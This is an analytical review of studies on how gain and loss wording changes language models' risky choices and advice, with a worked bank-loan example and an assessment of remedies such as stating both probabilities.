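Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem before answering, while conversational models answer directly. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared the two types in a study of 20 models, including intermediate training versions, and 360 people in the United States. Every model and person chose one option from each of three pairs.

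| Option A | Expected value | Option B | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 33.00 | 34% chance of 96 | 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 4,000 | 3,500 for certain | 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 0.70 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.80 |

The researchers presented each pair of options once as amounts to win and once as amounts to lose. They also swapped the order of the options, asked for different kinds of explanation, and sometimes replaced the stated probabilities with a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. They ran every version ten times on each model at temperature 1.

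The models fell into two clear groups, reasoning and conversational. The reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) chose much like an ideal agent that always takes the option with the higher expected value, with correlations of 0.86 to 1. The conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) had correlations with the ideal agent below 0.5. The order of the options had almost no effect on the reasoning models but a strong effect on the conversational ones. Ge and colleagues report that reasoning models were also largely insensitive to framing, while conversational models were highly sensitive to it.

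### What the frame-consistency score measures

The framing result rests on a score that needs some care. Write p_gain for the share of answers that choose option A when the amounts are winnings, and p_loss for the share that choose it when they are losses. The score is

frame consistency = 1 − average of |p_gain − (1 − p_loss)|

The formula compares p_gain with 1 − p_loss because turning winnings into losses makes the better option the worse one. An 80% chance of winning 5,000 is worth more on average than a certain 3,500, but an 80% chance of losing 5,000 costs more on average than a certain loss of 3,500. An agent that follows expected value should choose the gamble (A) in the first case and the sure loss (B) in the second, which gives p_gain = 1, p_loss = 0 and a perfect score of 1.

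The two versions are thus different bets, since winning 3,500 and losing 3,500 are different outcomes. In the troubled-loan example, by contrast, both descriptions leave the lender with the same money. Four simple ways of choosing in the second pair show that a score built on different bets can give odd results.

| Way of choosing | Chooses A when winning | Chooses A when losing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
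| Follow expected value | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Take the sure gain, gamble on the loss | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Always take the sure amount | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The second row, the pattern that prospect theory predicts for people, gets full marks. The last row describes someone who dislikes risk and behaves the same way in both versions, and it gets none. This may help explain why the people in the experiment scored more like reasoning models than conversational ones, which Ge and colleagues found surprising. Their result therefore doesn't show that people are less prone to framing effects than conversational models are.

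The finding about reasoning models is stronger, because their choices also tracked expected value. A model that reliably calculates expected values should make the same choice however the outcomes are worded. But this is an inference, because the experiment never gave a reasoning model the same choice in two wordings.

### What the paired open models suggest

To find out what separates the two groups, Ge and colleagues compared conversational and reasoning versions of the same open models, whose developers publish the trained parameters. They fitted a formula in which the chance of choosing A depends on how much better A seems:

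P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u_A − u_B)))

Here u is the value of an option and β is decisiveness. The model chooses almost at random when β is close to 0 and almost always takes the option with the higher value when β is large. The researchers estimated β separately for gains and losses and limited it to between 0.01 and 1,000. These are the estimates for choices with stated probabilities.

| Open model | Conversational version, gains | Conversational version, losses | Reasoning version, gains | Reasoning version, losses |
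|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 403 |
| Qwen3 30B | 56 | 0.01 | 726 | 1,000 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 215 | 121 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Both conversational Qwen models chose fairly predictably among gains and almost at random among losses. GPT-4.1 was similar, with estimates of 205 for gains and 0.01 for losses. A model that always picks the better gain but chooses at random among losses scores only 0.5 for frame consistency, so at least some of the conversational models' low scores may come from randomness in one frame. The estimates are imprecise, and the researchers caution against reading much into the exact values, but the reasoning version was more decisive in every pair.

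They conclude that training in mathematical reasoning is probably what separates the groups. The Olmo pair complicates this. Its conversational version started from an early checkpoint of the reasoning version, so it had already received some reasoning training, but it became less decisive after further fine-tuning. Perhaps the training helps only if the model still works through the problem when it answers.

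The experiment can't separate the effect of training from the effect of writing out the calculation. When Ge and colleagues asked for a brief mathematical explanation instead of a one-sentence one, most conversational models' choices came no closer to expected value, and many moved further from it. However, the prompt asked for "A" or "B" plus an explanation, so a model could state its choice first and do the calculation too late to improve it. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't compare answering first with explaining first.

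### Does a computable answer protect against framing?

Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the steady group here, yet in FrameBench-HPS it changed its advice with the frame in about a third of cases. So did GPT-5, the predecessor of GPT-5.1. The two results are compatible if reasoning models are steady only when they can calculate an answer. In the experiment by Ge and colleagues, multiplying each payoff by its probability always gives one option a higher expected value. The FrameBench-HPS prompts don't state the payoffs, so the model must judge whether, say, a 60% chance of success is good enough, and the wording may influence that judgement.

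This is a hypothesis, and the two experiments differ in other ways that could explain the contrast. FrameBench-HPS allowed the answer "uncertain", which accounts for nearly all of its changes, and the frame-consistency score measures something different from a change of advice.

One piece of evidence comes from the lists of past payoffs. A model has to estimate the probabilities from such a list before it can calculate anything. A list of 20 similar loans, for example, can show a default rate of 5% or 10%, but not 8%. All of the leading models moved away from expected value when they saw lists, the conversational ones dramatically and the reasoning ones moderately. This fits the hypothesis, but the result measures how closely the models followed expected value and is only weak evidence about framing.

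*An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk* (Payne, 2025) tested this more directly by giving five models written scenarios with a safe, a moderately risky and a very risky option, all with the same expected value. The framing effect disappeared when Payne removed the story and gave two of the models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, the same structure in mathematical notation. o3 answered that the options were equal in all 200 trials, and GPT-4o did so in 196 of 200. When Payne required them to choose, both models took the certain option in every valid answer, regardless of the frame.

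GPT-4o is a conversational model, and its choices shifted strongly with the wording in the written scenarios, so the type of model can't be the whole explanation. However, the mathematical version left very little to judge. The answers that Payne prints treat value as directly proportional to the payoff, which real decisions rarely require, so the three options are equal by definition.

### When the calculation ends in a tie

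The written scenarios also stated every payoff and probability, which is a problem for the simple form of the hypothesis. The next table shows how often the five models, taken together, chose the safe option.

| Scenario | Gain frame | Loss frame | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% | 80.8 |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% | 42.3 |
| Maritime crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% | 30.4 |
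| Border dispute, in French | 40.0% | 24.8% | 15.2 |
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% | −3.2 |
| Trade route | 82.1% | 88.0% | −5.9 |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% | −45.6 |

Payne concludes that context largely determines how a model handles risk. He thinks models have learned from human language the attitudes that go with each subject, so a model is more likely to gamble when it is behind in a contest and more likely to be cautious when the subject is a career. The spread in the table suggests that a framing gap measured on one subject may not carry over to another.

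But several of these differences probably aren't strictly framing effects, because the facts changed along with the wording. The championship game is tied in the gain version, but in the loss version the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left, so half a point is useless and the gamble is sensible. GPT-4o's explanation, which Payne prints, is much the same. In the career scenario, the loss version adds widespread layoffs, which make a guaranteed job more attractive. The territorial disputes are closer to a fair comparison, although the loss version describes the land as rightfully the country's own and the gain version presents the crisis as an opportunity to extend control.

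The reasoning models also shifted in these disputes. On a scale where the safe option scores 0 and the riskiest scores 2, the loss version of the border dispute raised o3's average by 0.27. It raised Claude Sonnet 4's average by 0.64 without its thinking mode and by 0.56 with it. Across all the scenarios, Payne found no consistent difference between models that reasoned at length and models that didn't.

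The equal expected values could reconcile this with the steadiness of the reasoning models in the other experiment. In two answers that Payne prints, o3 correctly calculated that each option was worth 0.5 points, but it deployed forces in one, citing deterrence, and negotiated in the other, citing the danger of escalation. Because the options tied, o3 chose between them on other considerations, and the wording could influence how much weight each received.

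The hypothesis therefore needs to be narrower: a reasoning model resists framing when a calculation favors one option, but is vulnerable when the calculation is impossible or ends in a tie. The options also tie in two of the four topics used by Chandramouli and Gernand, and the other two topics lack the exact probability needed for a firm calculation. Their scenarios may therefore be unusually likely to produce framing effects, even in models that would be less affected if one option were clearly better.

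For conversational models, a computable answer doesn't seem to be enough. Those in the experiment by Ge and colleagues departed from expected value even though every pair had a winner. Bini and colleagues tried telling their models to follow a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility, and this didn't make the answers to prospect-theory questions more rational. (The procedure asked for a utility function that dislikes risk without specifying one, so the models still had to make up part of the calculation.)

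The loan with an 8% chance of default would allow a direct test using three versions of the prompt. The first would give only the chance of default or of no default, as FrameBench-HPS does. The second would add the terms used earlier, a 4% return without default and a 40% loss with it, which favour approval because the expected profit is 0.48%. The third would lower the return without default to about 3.48%, making the expected profit zero. A researcher would give the same reasoning model each version in both frames, in separate conversations, and allow the same answers each time.

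If the narrower hypothesis is right, the framing gap should be small in the second version and larger in the other two. If the gap is just as large in the second version, the ability to calculate the answer doesn't explain why the reasoning models stayed steady. The test should use the model the bank intends to use, because the newest models in these choice experiments, GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, date from late 2025.

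## Why wording changes the judgement and when that is an error

When an experimenter changes only the wording and the answers change, the wording must be the cause, but the result doesn't show how. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026), models chose option B in 4.3% of answers to one prompt and in 68.8% of answers to a logically equivalent one. The paper cautions that even a gap of this size can't show whether the models' training made them sensitive to framing.

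The framing gap has several possible explanations, and more than one may be right. Under some of them the gap appears to be a plain error, while under others the model may have picked up real information from the wording.

### Associations with good and bad outcomes

Language models learn from text which words tend to occur together. "Default" often appears near missed payments and losses, so it may make an unfavourable answer more likely even if the model represents the chance of default as only 8%. Levin and colleagues similarly explained the minced beef result by the pleasant associations of "lean" and the unpleasant associations of "fat".

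If this is right, pleasant or unpleasant material should sway a model even when it has nothing to do with the decision. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, tested this with eight GPT models that chose repeatedly between a bond and a stock. The bond always paid $3, while the stock either paid $10 or lost $10. A good stock had a 75% chance of paying and a bad one had a 25% chance, and the models had to judge from past payoffs which kind they had. Before each choice, a model saw a picture, such as a marriage proposal or a defeated sports team, and described the memories the picture brought to mind. The models were told that the picture was unrelated to the investment.

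If p is the probability that the stock is good, the stock's expected payoff is 10p − 5 dollars. This payoff exceeds the bond's $3 only when p is above 0.8. A single $10 payoff raises p from 0.5 to 0.75, so a model that maximises its expected payoff should still choose the bond.

Zheng sorted the pictures into ten groups, from most negative to most positive. Each step up raised the chance of choosing the stock by 1.68 percentage points. The paper multiplies this by ten to get its headline figure of 16.8 points, but only nine steps separate the bottom group from the top, so the difference is about 15 points. Each step changed the model's stated probability that the stock was good by 0.03 points. The pictures therefore seem to have changed what the models did with a probability more than the probability itself. This is similar to the loan example, where the prompt gives the model the probability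 and only the verdict can change.

The order of the questions may explain part of this contrast. The models chose soon after seeing the picture, but they stated their probability only after learning the stock's latest payoff. When Zheng asked for the probability straight after the picture, the picture had a small effect on the probability too. The models' choices also departed from their stated probabilities when there were no pictures, so association can't be the only reason for the mismatch.

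Zheng chose the pictures at random, so the experiment shows that they caused the shift in choices. The evidence for the role of the recalled memories is weaker. Among models that saw the same picture, those that described happier memories chose the stock more often, but this is only a correlation because Zheng didn't control what they recalled. A second experiment did intervene, by further training GPT-4o-mini on invented texts. The model chose the stock 59% of the time after positive financial news and 34% after negative news. Even restaurant reviews made a difference (51% after positive reviews and 42% after negative ones).

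These results show that the tone of a text can affect an unrelated choice. They are less direct evidence about framing, because a picture adds material to the prompt, whereas a frame restates a fact already there. The simplest version of the explanation, that one prompt contains a pleasant noun and the other an unpleasant one, also doesn't fit FrameBench-HPS, because its loss template only negates the positive outcome. For tone to explain the difference there, the model would have to associate the whole phrase "will not lead to a positive financial outcome" with bad prospects. The pictures also had a weaker effect on the GPT-5 models than on the older ones, while GPT-5 was among the more sensitive models in FrameBench-HPS.

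A model might also respond to the wording because it associates the prompt with framing experiments. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), the framing effect in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, depended on the prompt naming the experiment. With the name included, the framing gap was 62 percentage points on the classic scenario and 79 on an invented one that wasn't about medicine. There was only one scenario of each kind, so the larger gap on the invented one may not be general. Simple recall of a memorised answer can't explain the gap on the invented scenario, but the model may have learned that people in framing experiments are supposed to answer differently under the two wordings, and done the same. This explanation fits FrameBench-HPS poorly, because its prompts ask for everyday advice and don't mention an experiment.

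### Ratios that depend on the wording

Suppose a lender is comparing two borrowers, one with an 8% chance of default and the other with a 4% chance. In the loss frame, which gives the chances of default, the first borrower is twice as likely to default as the second. In the gain frame, which gives the chances of repayment as 92% and 96%, the second borrower is only about 4% more likely to repay (96/92 = 1.04). The difference is 4 percentage points either way, but a model that responds to ratios will treat it as large in the loss frame and small in the gain frame.

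Both ratios are correct. On a $10,000 loan with the terms used earlier (a 4% return without default and a 40% loss with it), lending to the second borrower instead of the first halves the expected loss from defaults, from $320 to $160, and raises the expected interest by about 4%, from $368 to $384. Expected profit rises from $48 to $224. A lender needs both the expected loss and the expected interest to calculate that profit, and it would be an error to treat either ratio as a measure of how much better the second loan is.

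If association explains the effect, the loss frame should make both borrowers look worse. The ratio explanation instead predicts that the frame will change how far apart the borrowers look, by an amount that depends on how high or low the probabilities are.

| Chances of default | Ratio of default chances | Ratio of repayment chances |
|---|---|---|
| 8% and 4% | 2.00 | 1.04 |
| 52% and 48% | 1.08 | 1.08 |
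| 96% and 92% | 1.04 | 2.00 |

Every pair is 4 points apart. If ratios matter, the loss frame should strengthen the preference for the safer borrower in the first row, leave it unchanged in the second, and weaken it in the third.

FrameBench-HPS can't test this because each of its prompts describes a single action. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* notes that, in people, framing effects on risk-taking change when outcomes are given as percentages of lives saved instead of numbers of lives. This makes the ratio explanation plausible, but it concerns a different change of format and doesn't show that models compare ratios.

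### The form of the question and answer

A model's answer may also depend on the form of the question. Suppose a model tends to answer "yes", either because it favours the word or because "yes" is often the first option listed. It would then approve a loan when a bank asks "Should we approve this loan?" and reject the same loan when the bank asks "Should we reject this loan?"

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated these influences in ten models, using 20 moral dilemmas and about 1.35 million trials. The method reverses one feature of the question at a time. For the loan, let p₊ be the chance that the model favours approval when "yes" means approve, and p₋ the chance that it favours approval when "no" means approve. Then

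z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 and b = p₊ − p₋

Here z measures the model's tendency to favour approval, and b measures its tendency to answer "yes" whichever question is asked. Suppose the model answers "yes" to "approve?" 70% of the time and "yes" to "reject?" 50% of the time. It favours approval in 70% of the first set of answers and 50% of the second, so z and b are both 0.2. A model with no tendency towards either "yes" or "no" would favour approval equally often in both sets.

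With its reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed a large bias, scoring −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. A pull towards the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this and a pull towards the option printed last for −0.21, though the model gave fewer usable answers than planned. GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased on the same test, at −0.08, but when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and varied their order, it favoured affirming whatever the question proposed, by 0.42. Reasoning reduced some of these biases but not others.

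Huang also found that the pull mattered most when a model was close to undecided. The paper describes this with a curve:

p± = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ ± m)/s))

where θ is the model's underlying leaning, m is how far the question's form shifts it, and s is how gradually the model moves from one answer to the other. Suppose m and s are both 0.2. If the model is evenly torn (θ = 0), it favours approval 73% of the time under one form and 27% under the other. If it strongly favours approval (θ = 0.8), the figures are 99% and 95%. The form shifts the leaning by the same amount in both cases, but the gap falls from 46 points to 4. If the frame of a statistic works in the same way, it will matter most for borderline loans, as the earlier profit calculation suggested.

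To check whether the answer format was responsible for the inconsistency, Huang let the models state their decisions in their own words and had other models classify the responses. These classifications agreed closely with ratings collected on numerical scales (median correlation 0.87). This supports the view that much of the inconsistency came from requiring a yes-or-no answer.

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, found a related problem in 14 models acting as judges. They asked each model, for example, whether a text was toxic and, in a separate prompt, whether it was non-toxic. A consistent judge should answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. On average across four tasks, GPT-5-mini was inconsistent in 5.7% of cases and the small Llama 3.2 1B in 66.3%. Llama models leaned towards agreeing and OpenAI's models towards rejecting, but by less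 than 3 points in every case, so a general tendency to answer "yes" or "no" probably explains only part of the inconsistency.

The researchers say their test isn't about gain and loss framing. This matters because FrameBench-HPS uses the same question and answer options under both frames. A constant bias towards "no" would lower recommendations equally under both, so answer format can't explain that framing gap by itself. Answer format becomes a serious rival explanation if a bank asks "Will this borrower repay?" in one version and "Will this borrower default?" in the other, because the question has changed along with the statistic.

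### Changes inside the model

Researchers can also look for framing in a model's hidden states, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next. A difference in hidden states between the two wordings might cause the change in judgement or merely accompany it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that reading hidden states reveals correlations, while activation patching can test causes. In patching, a researcher copies a hidden state from one run of the model into another and checks whether the answer changes.

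Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, read and altered the hidden states of three small open models. Their benchmark, FRAGILE, contains 24,070 decisions about ethics, medical triage, law and conflicting personal duties. They rewrote each decision to appeal to particular values, to stress short-term or long-term consequences, or to sound more vivid. They then compared how often these rewrites changed the model's choice with how often an ordinary paraphrase did. In the table, the paraphrase figure is in brackets.

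| Type of frame | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 39.9% (18.0%) | 36.3% (21.4%) | 47.2% (21.5%) |
| Time | 30.2% (23.3%) | 23.0% (15.9%) | 37.9% (19.8%) |
| Vividness | 17.4% (18.5%) | 8.6% (11.3%) | 14.0% (14.0%) |

The paper's headline figure is that framing changed an average of 28.6% of choices, but paraphrases alone changed about 18%, so the frames added only about 10 points. Vivid wording had no effect beyond that of a paraphrase. Appeals to values clearly had more effect than a paraphrase, but some of them may have changed the facts. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" became "a contested idea raising an open debate", which leaves out that the ideology is harmful.

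According to the abstract of *FRAGILE*, the changes were consistently in the direction the frame was meant to encourage. The design guarantees this, because there were only two options and each frame favoured the one the model hadn't originally chosen. The comparison with paraphrases is much better evidence.

The researchers read the hidden states with a "logit lens", which converts a state partway through the network into scores for possible next words. Frames that stressed the short term raised Mistral's scores for words such as "immediate" and "instantly". When the choice changed, the scores for the two options moved apart mainly in the later layers. This evidence is correlational, and some such movement is inevitable because the scores in the last layer determine the answer.

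In the intervention, the researchers added a direction meant to represent the model's own values to its hidden state, removed the directions that varied most with time and vividness, and told the model to rely on its core values. For the time frames, Llama's rate of changed choices fell from 30.2% to 13.3%. When they left out only the removal step, the rate rose to 45.6%. So the removed directions influence the choice, at least when the other two changes are in place, but the experiment doesn't show that the frames normally work through them. The lower rate could also mean that the model had become less responsive to changes in the text generally, including relevant ones.

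*Auditing Framing-Sensitive Behavioral Instability in Large Language Models for Mental Health Interactions (2026)* reached similarly limited conclusions. A simple classifier could predict a model's framing-related behaviour from its hidden states better than chance, even for types of frame the classifier hadn't been trained on, but much of that success came from the words in the prompt. Steering the hidden states partly changed the responses of several models, which the paper describes as preliminary evidence.

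Neither study used complementary probabilities. For the loan, a researcher could run an open model on "an 8% chance of default" and on "a 92% chance of no default", then patch hidden states from the first run into the second. If patching one layer turned an approval into a rejection, that would show where the wording takes effect, but not whether the model had made an error or a sensible inference.

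### When the choice of wording carries information

The explanations so far treat the two frames as giving the reader the same facts. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, set a stricter standard called information equivalence. Two frames meet it only if a listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. If the choice does carry information, a listener who responds to it may be reasoning well.

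People tend to describe something by whichever property is higher than usual. They are more likely to call a glass "half empty" if it started full, and listeners who hear "half empty" infer that it did. A broker who writes "8% chance of default" may therefore be hinting that most borrowers are less likely to default.

In *The Role of Inference in Attribute Framing Effects*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2017) tested whether such inferences are enough to produce a framing effect. Their 414 students read about a basketball player who had either made 40% of his shots or missed 60%. Some rated the player's value from 0 to 10, while others estimated how a typical player performs. The researchers gave each estimate to another student, who read both that the player had made 40% of his shots and that he had missed 60%, and then rated him.

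| Original wording | Rating by students who saw it | Estimate of shots a typical player makes | Rating by students given only the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made 40% | 4.93 | 42.1% | 5.50 |
| Missed 60% | 3.42 | 49.0% | 4.46 |

The students in the last column all read the same description of the player, yet their ratings differed by 1.04 points, compared with 1.51 for those who saw a single frame. The two gaps were not statistically distinguishable. So inferences about what is typical can produce a framing effect without any difference in wording, though this doesn't prove that association plays no part. The description also called the player's performance "quite unusual", which may have encouraged students to guess what was typical. In a second experiment, people who knew more about basketball showed a smaller framing effect for basketball, which fits with their having less need to guess.

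Sensitivity to wording can be a sign of good comprehension. "Girls are just as good as boys at math" states that the groups are equal but implies that boys set the standard. In two experiments with 1,593 people, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (*How syntax promotes stereotypes*, 2026) found that those who were better at spotting this implication were more likely to be swayed by it. The experiments concern word order, not statistics, but they are evidence against attributing every framing effect to carelessness.

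The loan shows how the inference could work. Suppose a lender thinks the typical chance of default is equally likely to be 4% or 12%, and the broker knows which it is. When a borrower is riskier than usual, the broker writes "8% chance of default" 70% of the time and "92% chance of no default" 30% of the time. When the borrower is safer than usual, the broker reverses these percentages. After reading the default wording, the lender should put a 70% probability on the typical rate being 4%, which makes the expected typical rate 0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 12% = 6.4%. After reading the other wording, the lender should expect a typical rate of 9.6%. The lender can therefore correctly judge the same 8% loan to be riskier than average after reading the default wording and safer than average after reading the other.

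A language model might have learned this habit from the human writing in its training data. A researcher could test this by adapting the basketball experiment. They would show the model one frame, ask for the typical default rate, and then give the same model that estimate and both probabilities in a new conversation. If the estimates don't differ between frames, the model isn't making the inference.

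Chandramouli and Gernand found that extra information rarely removed the gap, but this is a weak test of the defence. The models mostly opened cards about the worst case and about reliability, which don't show what is typical.

### Reading "92%" as "at least 92%"

Mandel offered a different defence in 2014, arguing that people often read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200 people will be saved", and "400 people will die" as "at least 400 people will die". On that reading, the two sure options in the disease problem aren't equivalent. The first allows for more survivors and the second for more deaths, so it would be sensible to choose the first and reject the second. In one of his experiments, only the participants who read the numbers as minimums showed a framing effect.

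If a percentage is read as "at least" that percentage, "92% will repay" would mean that 92% or more of a group of loans will be repaid. "8% will default" would mean that 8% or more will default, so 92% or fewer will be repaid, assuming default is the only alternative to repayment. Both statements would then be true only if exactly 92% are repaid.

Mandel expected the wording "exactly 200 people will be saved" to remove the effect. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, challenged his interpretation, and Mandel published a reply in 2020. Asking people how they understood the numbers also gives weaker evidence than changing the wording, because those who answer "at least" may differ from the rest in other ways.

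*Rationalising Framing Effects* raises a philosophical objection, arguing that a reader is justified in taking a number as a minimum only if that is what it actually means in the sentence. Evidence that people read it that way explains their choices but doesn't make them rational. "At least" may be a fair reading for a count of lives saved. It is harder to defend for "an 8% chance of default" on a single loan, where the figure is normally an estimate that could be too high or too low. If the bank tells the model this in its instructions, the model has no reason to read the figure as a minimum.

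### When the defence fails

The argument from information holds only if someone chose the wording for a reason connected with the facts. If the bank's software prints "chance of default" for every applicant, the broker's 70% and 30% both become 100%. The lender then learns nothing about the borrower from the wording, and their estimate of the typical rate stays at 8%, halfway between 4% and 12%. The same is true if a coin toss selects the frame, or if a salesperson describes every loan, good or bad, by its chance of repayment.

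FrameBench-HPS used templates to write both versions of every prompt, so its frames carried no information about the decisions, but the models weren't told this. A model that usually advises people who choose their own words might have a useful habit of treating wording as information, which would mislead it on the benchmark. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* uses "error" for a violation of a rational norm in the laboratory and "mistake" for a poor decision with consequences in ordinary life, and points out that an error doesn't imply a mistake. For a bank that uses a template, the benchmark is close to ordinary use. The bank can tell the model that software chose the wording, and any framing gap that remains can't be justified by what a speaker might have meant.

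The defence also weakens when the prompt already gives the information that the frame would otherwise suggest. If the file states that 8% of similar borrowers default, the wording adds nothing about the typical rate.

Even a sound inference about other borrowers justifies changing only some judgements. The inference can matter if the lender has limited funds and must choose among applicants, because a low typical default rate suggests that better loans are available. It shouldn't change the estimated profit on this loan, which is 0.48% on the terms used earlier, whether the average borrower is safer or riskier. If the lender can fund every profitable loan and asks only whether this one should make a profit, a model that answers "yes" under one frame and "no" under the other has made an error.

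## Neutral wording, both probabilities, and instructions to ignore wording

A bank can try to prevent such errors by looking for wording that favours neither outcome, stating both probabilities, or telling the model to ignore how the probability is worded. The table shows the loan with an 8% chance of default in the two frames and then with each remedy.

| Form | What the model reads |
|---|---|
| Gain frame | There is a 92% chance that the borrower will not default. |
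| Loss frame | There is an 8% chance that the borrower will default. |
| Neutral wording | The estimated probability of default is 8%. |
| Balanced presentation | The probability that the borrower will not default is 92%; the probability that the borrower will default is 8%. |
| Loss frame with an instruction | Work out the probabilities of default and of no default, and judge by those and not by the wording. There is an 8% chance that the borrower will default. |

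### Why a single number can't be neutral

Neutral wording can leave out loaded words such as "only" or "likely", but a single probability has to refer to one outcome or the other. "The estimated probability of default is 8%" reads like a credit report, but it names the bad outcome just as the loss frame does. A blander term for default, such as "credit event", would soften the tone, but the number would still describe the same outcome. Calling the outcomes A and B doesn't help either, because the prompt must still explain which one is default.

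The neutral template in FrameBench-HPS has the same problem. It reads "The estimated probability of a positive outcome is {P}%", so it is almost a second gain frame. Unlike the gain template, it calls the number an estimate and doesn't specify the kind of positive outcome. Either detail could explain a difference between a model's answers to the neutral and gain prompts. Comparing the neutral and loss prompts would mostly repeat the comparison between gain and loss.

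Zhang and colleagues treat the neutral wording as secondary for this reason. They gave each model 960 neutral prompts but published no comparison of those answers with the others. The neutral answers affected the main analysis only because it excluded any group without a valid answer to all three wordings. Dropping that requirement added 14 groups and raised the category-change rate from 32.41% to 32.44%.

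A fair test of neutral wording would need two neutral sentences, one for each outcome, such as "the estimated probability of default is 8%" and "the estimated probability of no default is 92%". If a model gave the same answers to both, neutral wording would be enough to prevent the framing effect.

A bank can print "probability of default" in every file and get consistent answers without neutral wording. No applicant would then gain or lose from a broker's choice of words. But every file would describe the loan by its chance of default, which might make the model too strict with all applicants.

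### The remedy experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested balanced presentation, which they call probability canonicalization, and frame-robust prompting, which puts an instruction before the original wording. They used the 32 scenarios they had rewritten as conversational prompts, each with a single slot for the probability sentence. They had drawn 40 scenarios at random, ten from each domain, and set eight aside for checking the prompts.

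GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every prompt three times. With four chances of success and two frames, each condition has 32 × 4 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 2,304 answers. The researchers paired each gain answer with the loss answer from the same repetition, which gives 1,152 pairs. They calculated the confidence intervals by resampling whole scenarios, since answers about the same scenario aren't independent.

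| Condition | Category changes (95% interval) | Direct reversals | Risk shift (95% interval) | Average change in confidence, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original templates | 36.81% (32.20 to 41.49) | 0.95% | 0.363 | 0.504 |
| Conversational prompts | 34.20% (31.25 to 37.07) | 0.52% | 0.363 | 0.477 |
| Balanced presentation | 6.68% (5.12 to 8.51) | 0.35% | −0.010 (−0.032 to 0.010) | 0.145 |
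| Frame-robust prompting | 22.83% (19.88 to 25.87) | 1.56% | 0.154 (0.102 to 0.206) | 0.400 |

With the conversational prompts, 394 pairs received different recommendations. Stating both probabilities reduced this to 77, lowering the category-change rate by 27.52 percentage points (interval 24.13 to 30.82). The instruction to ignore wording reduced it to 263, lowering the rate by 11.37 points (7.64 to 15.19). Stating both probabilities also removed the average risk shift, while the instruction cut it by a little more than half.

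### Why the balanced prompts had to agree

In the paper's appendix, the balanced sentence for a 60% chance of success first gives the probability of a positive outcome as 60%, then ends with "the probability that it will not lead to a positive outcome is 40%". This sentence replaces both the gain sentence and the loss sentence, with its halves in the same order each time. The rest of the prompt is also the same, so the model receives identical text twice.

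Any disagreement can therefore come only from variation between repeated answers to an identical prompt. That variation was 7.12% with the conversational prompts, so 6.68% is about what one would expect.

Any fixed sentence would have had this effect. If the researchers had replaced every loss sentence with the matching gain sentence, the category changes would also have fallen to the level of noise, even though the prompts would have given only the favourable half. Deleting the probability from every prompt would have worked too. The experiment therefore doesn't show that giving a model both numbers makes it less sensitive to wording, or that two numbers work better than one.

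The guarantee is still useful to a bank. People may struggle to follow Kahneman and Tversky's advice to use one standard form, but software can apply a template to every file. The model would then get the same prompt for two applicants with the same odds, whatever their brokers had written.

A balanced sentence also has advantages over a fixed gain or loss sentence. A reader can't take "92% will not default" to mean "at least 92%" when the next words give the chance of default as 8%. Because the sentence mentions both outcomes, the reader also can't infer what is typical from which one was mentioned. The model could find the second number by subtraction, so including it adds no new fact, unlike the cards that Chandramouli and Gernand gave their models.

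The table compares the paper's design with two others that would test whether giving a model both numbers changes how it responds to wording.

| Gain and loss prompts | If the gap is no larger than same-frame disagreement | If the gap is larger |
|---|---|---|
| The same balanced sentence in both | This is the expected result for any model | Some other part of the prompts must differ |
| The original gain or loss sentence, then the same balanced sentence | Stating both numbers overcomes the original wording | The original wording still has an effect |
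| Both halves, with the good one first in one prompt and the bad one first in the other | The order has little effect | The order acts as a new frame |

The published results give differences within pairs, not how often the models recommended yes, no or uncertain, so they also don't show what the models advised when they read both numbers. For example, a model might answer "uncertain" to the gain frame, "no" to the loss frame, and "no" every time to the balanced sentence. The framing gap with the balanced sentence would then be zero, but every applicant would get the less favourable answer.

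### What the instruction achieved

The gain and loss prompts still differ under frame-robust prompting, so the result measures how the models respond to wording. The models were instructed to identify both probabilities before giving advice, to judge by the probabilities and facts rather than the phrasing, and to say what necessary information was missing. Category changes fell by a third but remained well above the variation between repeated answers.

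Zhang and colleagues suggest that rewriting the statistic works better than instructing the model in this setting, and they are right for a bank that only wants consistent output. But the two rates aren't comparable as evidence about the models, because only the instructed models were given differently worded sentences.

The answer format may also have weakened the instruction. The format put the recommendation first and the explanation last, so a conversational model had to answer yes, no or uncertain before writing either probability. Gemini 2.5 Pro can work out the probabilities before it replies, but the published results for the remedies are averages over the three models, so they don't show whether it benefited more. A follow-up could put fields for both probabilities before the recommendation and test whether the gap shrinks further.

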